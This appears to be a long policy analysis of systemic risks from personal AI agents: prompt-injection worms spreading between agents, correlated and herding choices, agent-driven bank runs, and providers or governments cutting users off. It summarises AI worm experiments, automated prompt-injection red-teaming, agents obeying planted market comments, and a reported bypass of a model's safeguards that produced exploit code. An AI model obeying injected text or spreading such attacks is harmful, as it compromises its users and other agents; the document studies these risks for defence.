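The branching ratio, β, is the average number of other agents to which one compromised agent spreads an attack. It equals an agent's number of contacts multiplied by the chance that the attack spreads to each one. If an agent has 15 contacts and a 10% chance of spreading the attack to each, β is 1.5.

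If β is below 1, each round of the attack is smaller than the last and it dies out. If β is above 1, the attack can grow until it begins to run out of new agents. Nagaraj and Lee's Theorem 2.7, which applies a standard result about random networks, gives the share of agents, S, that a large outbreak reaches:

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

The equation comes from calculating an agent's chance of escaping the attack. On average, β of its contacts would pass the attack on if they had it, and a share S of those contacts do have it, so the agent faces an average of βS successful attempts. In a large random network, the chance of facing none is e^(−βS), which must equal the share of agents that escape, 1 − S.

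For ten million agents, an attack that starts with one randomly chosen agent has these results:

| β | Agents compromised |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 on average |
| 0.9 | about 10 on average |
| 1.1 | 1.8 million (18%), if it takes off |
| 1.5 | 5.8 million (58%), if it takes off |
| 2 | 8.0 million (80%), if it takes off |

A small change in β near 1 has a large effect. An attacker who makes each message 25% more effective can raise a provider's β from an apparently safe 0.8 to the threshold of 1. The chance that an attack from a random starting point spreads widely is also S, so at β = 1.5 a single attempt fails 42% of the time, but the attacker can try again.

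Dividing the agents into ten segments with no contact between them limits the damage from one starting point. At β = 1.5, the attack still reaches 58% of its own segment, but that is only 5.8% of all agents. If the attacker starts in all ten segments and each attack takes off, the total returns to 58%. Random starting points are less reliable, but five in each segment, or 50 in all, would almost always be enough. Sending 50 emails is easy, so Nagaraj and Lee argue that segments need separate credentials and suppliers to make each one hard to enter. They also warn that separating technical connections isn't enough if the agents can still persuade one another through ordinary messages.

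The theorem assumes that contacts are spread randomly and fairly evenly, but real networks have hubs. Suppose 99% of agents have five contacts, 1% have 500 (an airline's booking agent, say), and the chance of passing on the attack is 1%. The average agent has about ten contacts, so β calculated from that average is 0.1, which appears harmless. But half of all contacts lead to a hub, and each compromised hub compromises about five more agents, so the attack grows by a factor of about 2.5 per round.

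The theorem also leaves out time, so it does not account for the provider's response. At β = 1.5, an attack that does not die out needs a little over 30 rounds to reach a million agents, which takes more than five hours if agents check their messages every ten minutes. A provider that noticed within an hour could stop most of the outbreak, but one that waited for complaints the next morning would be too late.

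The best-known experiments on this kind of spread date from 2024. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, in *Here Comes the AI Worm*, built a prompt that AI email assistants would copy into their own messages, and used it to send spam and extract personal data. They tested it in a laboratory on three models, including Gemini Pro and GPT-4. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues simulated a million agents that chatted in pairs and all used the same small open model. They gave one agent a specially altered image, and nearly all were compromised within about 30 rounds. These experiments show that spread is possible, but they can't give a value of β for today's agents, which run on much newer models with more checks.

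For personal agents in December 2026, β is probably well below 1. A dot's unprompted background work is read-only, so a malicious email it reads during this work can't make it write to anyone else. Most agents also deal mainly with websites and people rather than other agents. Both could change quickly. If a provider let its agents answer routine emails unprompted, the chance of passing on an attack might rise from 1% to 10%, which would raise β from 0.15 to 1.5 for an agent with 15 contacts.

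### The case for a single strong defender

A big provider can afford specialists that a small one can't. OpenAI, for instance, trained a model to invent prompt injections and test them against a simulated copy of its Atlas browser agent. The attacking model could read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't, and it found attacks that human testers had missed. OpenAI used those attacks to train a more resistant version of the agent. It gave this version to every Atlas user, whereas Blaster's victims had to install their patch themselves.

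Identical agents can also alert one another to attacks. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose that copies of the same program share the work of monitoring, so that a copy that detects an attack alerts the others. A large population also makes rare attacks easier to notice. If an attack succeeds against one user in 1,000, and one victim in 1,000 reports it, a provider with ten million users would get about ten reports, while one with 10,000 users would have only a 1% chance of getting any.

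These are strong arguments against having hundreds of tiny providers but weaker arguments for having only one, because a company with two million users can also pay for a good security team and would still get about two reports in that example. Beyond some size, which nobody has measured, extra users probably add more to what an attacker could gain than to the provider's defences.

Even an excellent team misses some flaws, and when everyone uses one provider, everyone is exposed to them. Meta had planned for a compromised agent, and NebuSec said each of Muse's controls worked as designed, yet the attack succeeded. Fast patches help only after defenders have found the flaw, and they can't recover what an attacker has already copied.

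## Agents that make the same choice at the same time

Even without an outage, bad update or attack, agents that work as designed can cause harm by all making the same choice at once. Suppose fog cancels the evening flights from a city, and 5,000 stranded passengers ask their agents to get them home. The fastest alternative is the 6 p.m. train, which has 400 free seats. If every agent tries to book it, 4,600 of them fail, and the slower coaches may leave half empty. Human travel agents would probably have disagreed about the best option, which would have spread the passengers out somewhat.

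Agents can make the same choice for three reasons. They may run on the same model, so they weigh the same facts in the same way. They may read the same information, such as a timetable or a news report, which can lead even quite different models to the same answer. Or they may react to one another, as when an agent sees a train filling up and hurries to book a seat.

Moving some passengers to another provider reduces only the similarity that comes from the model. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) take the part of agents' behaviour that goes beyond correcting an obvious error and split its variance into A, which agents on the same model family share, P, which all agents in the same environment share, and U, which is unique to each agent. The correlation between two agents is (A + P)/(A + P + U) if they run on the same family, and still P/(A +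 P + U) if they run on different families.

For example, if A is 0.3, P is 0.2 and U is 0.5, agents on one family have a correlation of 0.5. Splitting a large population equally among five families lowers the average correlation to 0.26, but splitting it among a hundred only lowers it to about 0.2. The remaining correlation is P, which comes from the shared environment and doesn't change when agents switch models.

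### How often models agree

The most useful measurements compare models with people. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 Americans and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching an unknown partner's answer, or for differing from it. Each model answered each of the 12 questions 50 times under each set of rules, with no memory of its earlier answers. The agreement rate is the chance that two independent answers are the same.

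| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The agreement rate for a question is the sum of the answers' squared shares (the Herfindahl index). The most common answer's share is always at least as large as this sum. So even when copies of a model were trying to avoid one another, on average at least 27% of them gave the same answer.

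Using several providers would make agents less likely to choose the same thing, but still more likely than people. If a population of agents were split equally among five models like these, two random agents trying to choose differently would still make the same choice about 13% of the time, more than three times the human rate. With no reason to match or differ, they would make the same choice about 41% of the time.

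The models could produce other valid answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, agreement fell to 12% between copies of the same model and to 4% between different models. The models mostly didn't do this without being prompted, and telling them that their partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

Copies of Google's small Gemma 3 model agreed 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time. Models that reason step by step before answering were better at differing, and most leading models now reason this way. The experiment dates from November 2025, so its averages may well overstate the problem for current agents. It also tested choices such as naming a flower, which are very different from choosing a mortgage.

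A better-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), looked at longer answers. It collected 50 responses from models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. It turned every response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored each pair for similarity, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen once produced the same motto word for word.

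These scores are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues studied scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of their similarity. But nobody asked people to answer the same requests, so it isn't clear whether the models' answers were more alike than people's would have been.

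Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. But the responses also contained many rarer comparisons, and changing the prompt reliably increased the variety. This fits the result Ballestero and colleagues got by asking for a list first. Much of the similarity seems to be a default that instructions can change, rather than a limit on what the models can do.

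### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Any two good agents should pick the cheaper of two identical kettles, so agreement alone isn't a fault. Shared mistakes are more worrying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs among 349 models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% at random.

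Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points to the agreement on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed with each other more often when they were wrong. So a person who has one accurate agent check another from a rival company gets less protection than they might expect.

The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat, because exam writers usually include one wrong answer that looks right, and people choose it too. Good students who missed the same question would also pick the same wrong answer more than a third of the time, though Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

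Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The rest of each decision was more alike between pairs of more capable models, while sharing a developer made no detectable difference. Averaging the decisions of many models removed only about half of the remaining variance, because the other half was common to the models.

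This evidence is weaker than it looks. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can affect much of the result. The measure also counts sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' views as "likeness", so more capable models may agree partly because they understand the scenarios better. Still, the much larger study by Kim and colleagues supports the same conclusion, and together the two studies make it doubtful that competition between top providers will produce very different agents.

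### When agreement helps

Making the same choice is useful when the goal is to coordinate. Two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time when rewarded for matching, more than twice as often as two people did. Agents that must choose the same meeting place or file format without talking should therefore do well, and better if they share a model.

Agents making the same choice at the same time can also help a market. Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in an asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They began with traders who bought and sold at random, then replaced more and more of them with agents. The more agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value, because the agents all noticed the same bargain and bought it.

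But the benefit depended on the information the agents read. In another version, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as it was with random traders. Depending on the model, only 42% to 68% of the agents' orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

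The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether agents obey planted text, much like prompt injection. Each simulated market used only one model, so the experiment can't show how much a mixture of models would have helped. But all the agents read the same comments, and a second model that believed them would have made the same mistake.

### Personal context

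Experiments that use bare questions, with no information about a user, could greatly overstate how alike agents would be in use. Real agents have information about the people they work for, so identical agents would make different dinner reservations for a vegetarian in Leeds and a steak lover in Texas.

Ballestero and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea by giving 14 of the models profiles of 50 of the human participants. The profiles listed gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education. They moved the models' answers closer to people's, but the models were still significantly worse than people at giving different answers. The test is fairly weak, because an agent with access to years of email knows far more than five facts about its principal.

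How much personal context helps agents make different choices probably depends on whether it is relevant to the choice. People's tastes in food vary, so their agents should choose different restaurants. But nearly everyone wants the cheaper of two identical flights, or wants to get their savings out of a bank that is about to fail, so even a detailed personal history won't make their agents choose differently.

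Context also doesn't settle every choice. If ten million people ask for a stapler and 70% have a preference that determines which one they get, the other three million get whatever the model chooses by default.

### Agents that react to one another

Agents may also watch what other agents do. Nagaraj and Lee add this to their common-shock model by making each agent's loss depend partly on everyone else's:

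Lₖ = aₖ · M · B + λ · L̄₋ₖ + ξₖ

In the new term, L̄₋ₖ is the average loss of all the other agents, and λ (lambda, which has a different meaning in the model of attackers) is how strongly an agent responds to it. At λ = 0, agents ignore one another. At λ = 0.5, an increase of 1 in the others' average loss adds 0.5 to the agent's own loss. Nagaraj and Lee require λ to be less than 1, because otherwise the reactions would never settle.

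Their Theorem 2.16 shows that the expected shortfall of the average loss approaches

(M · p / (1−τ) + μ) / (1−λ)

This is the earlier result divided by 1−λ. It comes from averaging the equation over all the agents. Each agent's loss counts equally in the averages that the others respond to, so the average of those averages is the overall average, L̄. In a large population this gives L̄ = M · B + λ · L̄ + μ, so L̄ = (M · B + μ)/(1−λ). A loss of 1 causes a reaction of λ, which causes a further reaction of λ², and so on, for a total of 1/(1−λ).

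In the earlier example, raising λ from 0 to 0.6 increases the expected shortfall from 0.75 to 1.875. But reactions of this kind only multiply an existing shock. If p is zero, the average loss rises from μ to μ/(1−λ), but it is the same every day.

Theorem 2.18 deals with agents that become more responsive in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee set every aₖ to zero, so the shock harms no agent directly, and every agent can run on a different model. The shock only raises λ from λ₀ to λ₁, for instance because agents trust their own information less when the news is confusing. The average loss is then v₀ = μ/(1−λ₀) on ordinary days and v₁ = μ/(1−λ₁) on stressful ones, and the expected shortfall approaches

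v₀ + (v₁ − v₀) · p / (1−τ)

Suppose μ = 0.15 and λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 on the 3% of days that are stressful (p = 3%). The average loss is then 0.167 on ordinary days and 0.375 on stressful ones. It is about 0.173 over all days but 0.292 over the worst 5% (τ = 0.95), and adding more agents doesn't reduce the average loss on those worst days. Agents on entirely different models can therefore still have large losses at the same time.

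The agents in this theorem are slightly less independent than that suggests, since they all face the same stressful event. The theorem's central assumption is also that agents follow one another more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. If λ stays constant, the theorem doesn't apply and only the multiplier in Theorem 2.16 remains.

Dividing the agents into separate groups reduces the risk, but only slowly as more groups are added. If agents respond only to others in their own group, and each group has its own good and bad days, the gap between the worst 5% of days and the average day falls from 0.119 to 0.023 with 16 groups, and to 0.011 with 64. A national banking scare would remove most of this benefit because it would affect all the groups at once.

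People also follow crowds, and may do so more than models. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), which repeated a classic test of financial professionals using language models instead. Each participant got some private information and could see what others had done. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models abandoned it to join a run of identical trades in at most 9% of decisions, while people did so in about 20%.

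This suggests that λ is low for an agent without special instructions. It rose when the researchers told the models to maximise profit, because the models then began to follow the crowd when that was profitable. A provider writes much of that kind of instruction for all its agents, so one edit could make millions of them more likely to follow one another.

The experiment also gave each participant different private information, whereas personal agents often read the same news. A million agents that ignore one another can still make the same choice at the same time if they all read one report and judge it the same way. An observer who saw only their choices couldn't tell this from herding.

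### Crowding into one product or road

Shopping agents show several of these effects on a small scale. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES and asked agents to choose one of eight similar products for "a typical person". Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands got no sales.

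A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the agents bought it. With Claude, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its share of purchases from 4.5% to more than 20%. All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns, so a mixture of models would spread purchases out more than any single model would. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect. Telling them also to put price first made them more sensitive to price, but some of the effect of position remained.

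An update could also shift demand overnight. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales shifted substantially between products, and the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. If all of a shop's customers had used that model, its bestsellers would have changed even though its customers, prices and stock stayed the same.

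*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets where customers' agents negotiated with businesses' agents. The models favoured whoever answered first, and a quick response gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer. All the models tested had this bias, so switching provider wouldn't remove it. If real agents behave this way, the restaurant with the fastest software could fill up while better ones nearby stay empty.

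For now, agents buy too little to empty many shelves. They placed about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders this year. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 orders would get about 16 from agents. Crowding will probably appear first where supply is small and fixed, as with concert tickets, medical appointments or seats on the last train.

The harm grows as more agents make the same choice. Suppose 6,000 drivers can take either of two roads into town, and each road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 200 cars on it. If the drivers split evenly, everyone takes 35 minutes. If all of them have agents that read the same traffic report and choose the same road, everyone takes 50 minutes and the other road is empty. When the next report shows this, all the agents may switch to the empty road and cause the same jam there.

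Now suppose only some of the drivers have agents, and the rest still split evenly. If 10% have agents, the average journey gets only nine seconds longer. At 50% it gets 3.75 minutes longer, and at 100% it gets 15 minutes longer. The extra delay grows with the square of the agents' share, so early experience with a few agents would make the problem look negligible. (Real drivers would notice the jam and avoid it, which should reduce the delay as long as enough of them are still choosing for themselves.)

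### The applicant whom everyone rejects

When many agents choose the same options, they also pass over the same others, and this matters more when the options are people, such as job applicants. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers, can make a whole group of employers worse off, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any of them.

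In one model, two firms hire from the same applicants, one after the other. Each firm can use its own imperfect judgement or a shared algorithm that ranks people slightly better. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next person on the same list. Using its own judgement, it might have spotted a good applicant whom the algorithm had underrated. Each firm may still do better individually by using the algorithm, so both adopt it and together hire weaker people than they could have.

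Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that when decision-makers share data or models, the same individuals may get bad results from all of them, as applicants might in the earlier example of lenders who all use one biased model.

Kim and colleagues simulated this with real résumés. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get no interviews. When each firm picked a model at random from a varied set, about 20% of applicants still got no interviews.

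Some of that 20% were probably unsuitable for the job, so the figure doesn't measure unfairness. Every firm in the simulation could also interview the same popular applicants, although each applicant can accept only one job. Kim and colleagues therefore ran another version with 60 applicants and 30 firms, in which each firm hired one person.

In that version, a single shared model gave successful applicants jobs they liked better. Applicants at the top of the list got offers from every firm and could choose, and the number of people hired hardly depended on how firms ranked them. The shared model also helped people who could make only a few applications, because extra applications made less difference. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. But applicants at the bottom of the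 list were rejected every time, which these averages mostly don't show.

Personal agents could leave small businesses without customers, like the stapler brands that nobody bought. Today, a plumber with a confusing website loses only the customers who misread it. If the agents of ten million households run on one model and that model misreads the site, the plumber loses nearly all of those households. The plumber might never find out why, since an agent that passes over a business doesn't usually tell the business its reason.

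### Four billion dollars in an hour

A bank run is a clear example of how choices that make sense for each person can do harm when many people make them at once. Banks lend out most of what depositors give them, so no bank can repay everyone at the same time. Leaving your money in the bank is safe if few others withdraw theirs, but if many do, those who wait may find the bank closed. A rumour can therefore bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived.

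Suppose a bank serves 4% of Muse's ten million users, or 400,000 people, and all of them let their agents manage their savings. Someone reports that the bank is in trouble. If each agent moves $10,000 elsewhere, $4 billion leaves within the hour. If every dollar that leaves prompts other agents to move another 50 cents (λ = 0.5), the total reaches $8 billion.

Human customers did something similar at Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. On 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. On 10 March they tried to withdraw another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank. If the 9 March withdrawals took about ten hours, they averaged $4.2 billion an hour, almost the same pace as in the example.

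Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were very different from typical households, though. Its ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion, and more than 90% of its deposits were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit. Its customers had good reason to withdraw their money, and many of them knew one another. A household with $10,000 in an American bank is fully insured, so a well-informed agent should tell it to leave the money there.

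An agent could still move the money to earn more interest. If another bank pays half a percentage point more, moving $10,000 earns an extra $50 a year. Most people wouldn't bother, and banks rely on this, but an agent could do it in a few minutes. A rate change could therefore start the same outflow without any rumour or fear, and deposit insurance wouldn't prevent it.

A bank with $40 billion in household deposits would lose 10% of them if $4 billion left. International rules on how much cash and easily sold assets a bank must hold generally assume that 3% to 10% of such deposits leave over a month of stress. Agents could withdraw that much in an hour, and if the bank had to sell bonds at a loss to cover the withdrawals, other depositors might then have a real reason to leave.

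Several things make this unlikely today. Few people have given an agent control of their savings, banks limit the size of transfers, and a dot can't make a payment until its principal confirms it. If only one in ten people confirmed within the hour, $400 million would leave instead of $4 billion. However, 400,000 people would be getting the same alarming request at the same moment, so their answers wouldn't be independent either. (Ways to slow agents down, such as random delays and automatic pauses, come later with the other engineering measures.)

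Since at least 2019, central banks have warned about AI and herding, mostly among professional investors. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2025 that firms using AI could take increasingly similar positions and amplify shocks in a crisis. In December 2025, a scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, published a report on AI. Ross and colleagues cite it for the concern that firms using similar models will behave more alike and become harder to supervise.

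Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, try to estimate the danger when investors share AI signals. Their model has a multiplier of the same form as the one in Theorem 2.16, with a feedback strength of between 0.15 and 0.35 in place of λ. This would make the worst losses 18% to 54% larger. They base the estimate on the holdings that 10,957 American investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024.

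That range needs a lot of caution. Meng and Chen estimate that about 70% of managers use AI, but they infer this from how similar the managers' holdings became. Holdings can converge for other reasons, such as the popularity of the same few technology shares. Professional managers are also a poor guide to households, which have historically left their money where it was.

The Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, considers households more directly. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), the review recognises that when people or firms hand decisions to AI, a regulator may be unable to identify who is responsible for the result. A run by personal agents would be an extreme case, because each of the 400,000 agents would have been looking after $10,000 as its principal wanted.

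## The power to cut people off

Someone can also stop a working agent on purpose. The agent's principal sees what looks like an outage, but engineers have nothing to repair, so the agent stays off until whoever made the decision reverses it. This can happen in at least seven ways.

| Route | Who decides | Notice | What the principal can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | The provider, often after an automated check | Often none | Ask the provider to review it |
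| Exclusion of a region or group | The provider or a government | None to a few weeks | Very little |
| Retirement of a model | The provider | None to several months | Complain or leave |
| New prices or terms | The provider | Days to about a month | Cancel |
| Commercial dispute | Either company | Days to months, depending on the contract | Very little, as an outsider to the contract |
| Insolvency or closure | Owners, creditors or a court | Sometimes days | Claim a refund, usually behind other creditors |
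| Government order | Officials | Sometimes hours | Hope that the provider objects |

In 2025, the consumer terms of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all let the company suspend people who broke its rules. Google promised advance notice where reasonably possible, and Meta promised to explain how to request a review, both with exceptions. OpenAI took appeals through its support team. Anthropic could suspend a suspected rule-breaker without notice, or end a subscription for any other reason if it refunded the unused part. Each company hears appeals against its own decisions. Users who lose an appeal can try a court or an arbitrator, but few will do that over a $20 subscription.

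A suspension can take away much more than the agent. In 2021 Google disabled a San Francisco father's account after its software flagged photos of his son that he had taken for a doctor. He lost his Google email, contacts and phone service. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, The New York Times reported the following year.

Closures can be just as abrupt. When the start-up Humane sold most of its assets to HP in February 2025, it gave owners of its AI Pin, a wearable assistant, ten days' notice that the device would stop connecting to the company's servers.

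### When users push back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because the old model suited their work and others because they had grown attached to its manner. Within about a day Altman said it would return for paying subscribers, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future retirement. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, and on 13 February it retired the model from ChatGPT despite further protests.

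OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is at most 800,000 people. The percentage understates demand, because free users could no longer choose the model, but the group was clearly much smaller than the one that lost it in August.

Competition also gives users some power. In July 2026 Anthropic planned to drop Fable 5, its best public model, from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, but it then kept the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026) argues in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that a strong new rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had made the original plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. Subscribers to the cheaper plans got only a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay by use, so they effectively lost Fable 5, according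 to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*.

For a personal agent, a retirement would probably work like any other model update, because the agent would keep running on the replacement.

### Customers caught in a dispute

Cursor lets programmers choose among several companies' models. After SpaceX bought it, OpenAI told SpaceX on 28 August 2026 that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes with Cursor, so it may gain customers from the decision, though it doesn't give that as a reason.

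OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice that it would stop supplying models, the most that the contract provided for. Cursor was also well placed to cope because it already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026).

The coding tool Windsurf said in June 2025 that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reported to be about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. That is a reasonable position towards a competitor, but Windsurf's customers were in the middle of their work when they had to find another way to use Claude.

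### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of security partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US Commerce Department sent a letter three days later ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

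The two sides disagreed about why this was necessary. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, contrasts this with Anthropic's account that the flaws were minor, already known and easy for other public models to find.

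Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. That is good evidence that this bypass added little danger, although Anthropic had the most to gain from saying so. The Commerce Department gave no details of its concern in its letter.

According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, President Trump had already told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with abilities similar to Fable 5's. This makes retaliation a plausible motive, but officials could also have been sincerely worried about Fable 5.

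Users lost less than the phrase "kill switch" suggests, because Anthropic's older models kept working and nobody had had Fable 5 for more than three days. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the British MP Al Carns complained of hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly losing access, but few of them can have come to depend on the model in that time. Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to people who had paid specifically to use Fable 5, if they cancelled by 20 June (Tech Jacks Solutions, *AI Models News*, 2026), so they had to decide before anyone knew when it would return.

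Large organisations got their access back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, in the words of a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of almost 19 days.

Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and passes them to an older model. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for testing. Some of this continued their existing work together, so the order wasn't the only reason for the promises.

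The legal basis for the order is shaky. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require an export licence immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. When someone in London uses Fable 5, the model stays on Anthropic's servers, and export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to some remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and its users had no formal part in the process.

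### Why a threat can be enough

Suppose a provider tells its users to accept new terms that cost each of them $5 a month, or lose their agents. Anyone who leaves must spend 15 hours teaching a new agent their preferences, reconnecting accounts and checking its work. If they value their time at $20 an hour, those hours are worth $300, as much as the new terms would cost over five years, so most people will accept. With ten million users, the provider gains $600 million a year without cutting anyone off.

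Much of this loss also discourages people from switching during an outage, because a new agent would have no memory of them and no access to their accounts. The engineering measures address how much of that memory a person can take to a rival. People who are out of practice at these jobs can't easily manage without an agent while they look for another. If no rival is as good, part of the loss continues after they switch.

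Most of these harms grow the longer someone uses an agent. The order to withdraw Fable 5 after three days caused inconvenience, but the same order against an agent that had run someone's household for three years could leave that person unsure which bills were due.

A threat can work even if people doubt that the provider means it. A person has reason to comply when

p × L > D

where p is the chance of being cut off for refusing, L is the loss from being cut off and D is the cost of complying. If L is $300 and p is only 10%, it makes sense to accept any demand that costs less than $30. The economist Albert Hirschman made a similar argument about countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A country that can interrupt trade has influence over partners who would struggle to replace it, even while the trade continues.

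A provider's threat to cut off one person is more believable than a threat to cut off everyone. If subscribers pay $20 a month, the provider loses $20 a month by cutting off one of them and $200 million a month by cutting off ten million. A lone user therefore has little bargaining power, but a large group can make a provider back down. This is probably part of why OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 but not in February 2026.

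### One letter to reach everyone

A government doesn't lose subscriptions when it threatens a provider, so the risk of losing them doesn't restrain it. The provider could lose all its customers' business at once, which gives it a strong reason to comply.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 may be an example. On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to release it to everyone. The government cleared a broad launch around 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it was already discussing its models with the government, but it had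 just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

An executive order of 2 June said that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing of AI models. The government has since completed its "voluntary framework" for reviewing models but has not published it. Conner (2026) pointed out in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposes many of the administration's policies, worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. It presents this as a hypothetical, and there is no evidence that it has happened.

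Personal agents would make narrower orders easier to carry out. The June order affected everyone because Anthropic couldn't tell who was foreign. An agent that books flights may have its user's passport details, and it probably has their address, employer and bank too. A provider could use this information to cut off one nationality, one profession or one person. Such an order would anger fewer people, so a government might be more willing to issue it.

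American sanctions already cut people off in a somewhat similar way. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, told *Le Monde* in 2025 that after the United States sanctioned him, American companies closed his accounts and Expedia cancelled a hotel booking he had made in France. Someone in his position who relied on an American company's AI agent could lose the tool they would use to find alternatives.

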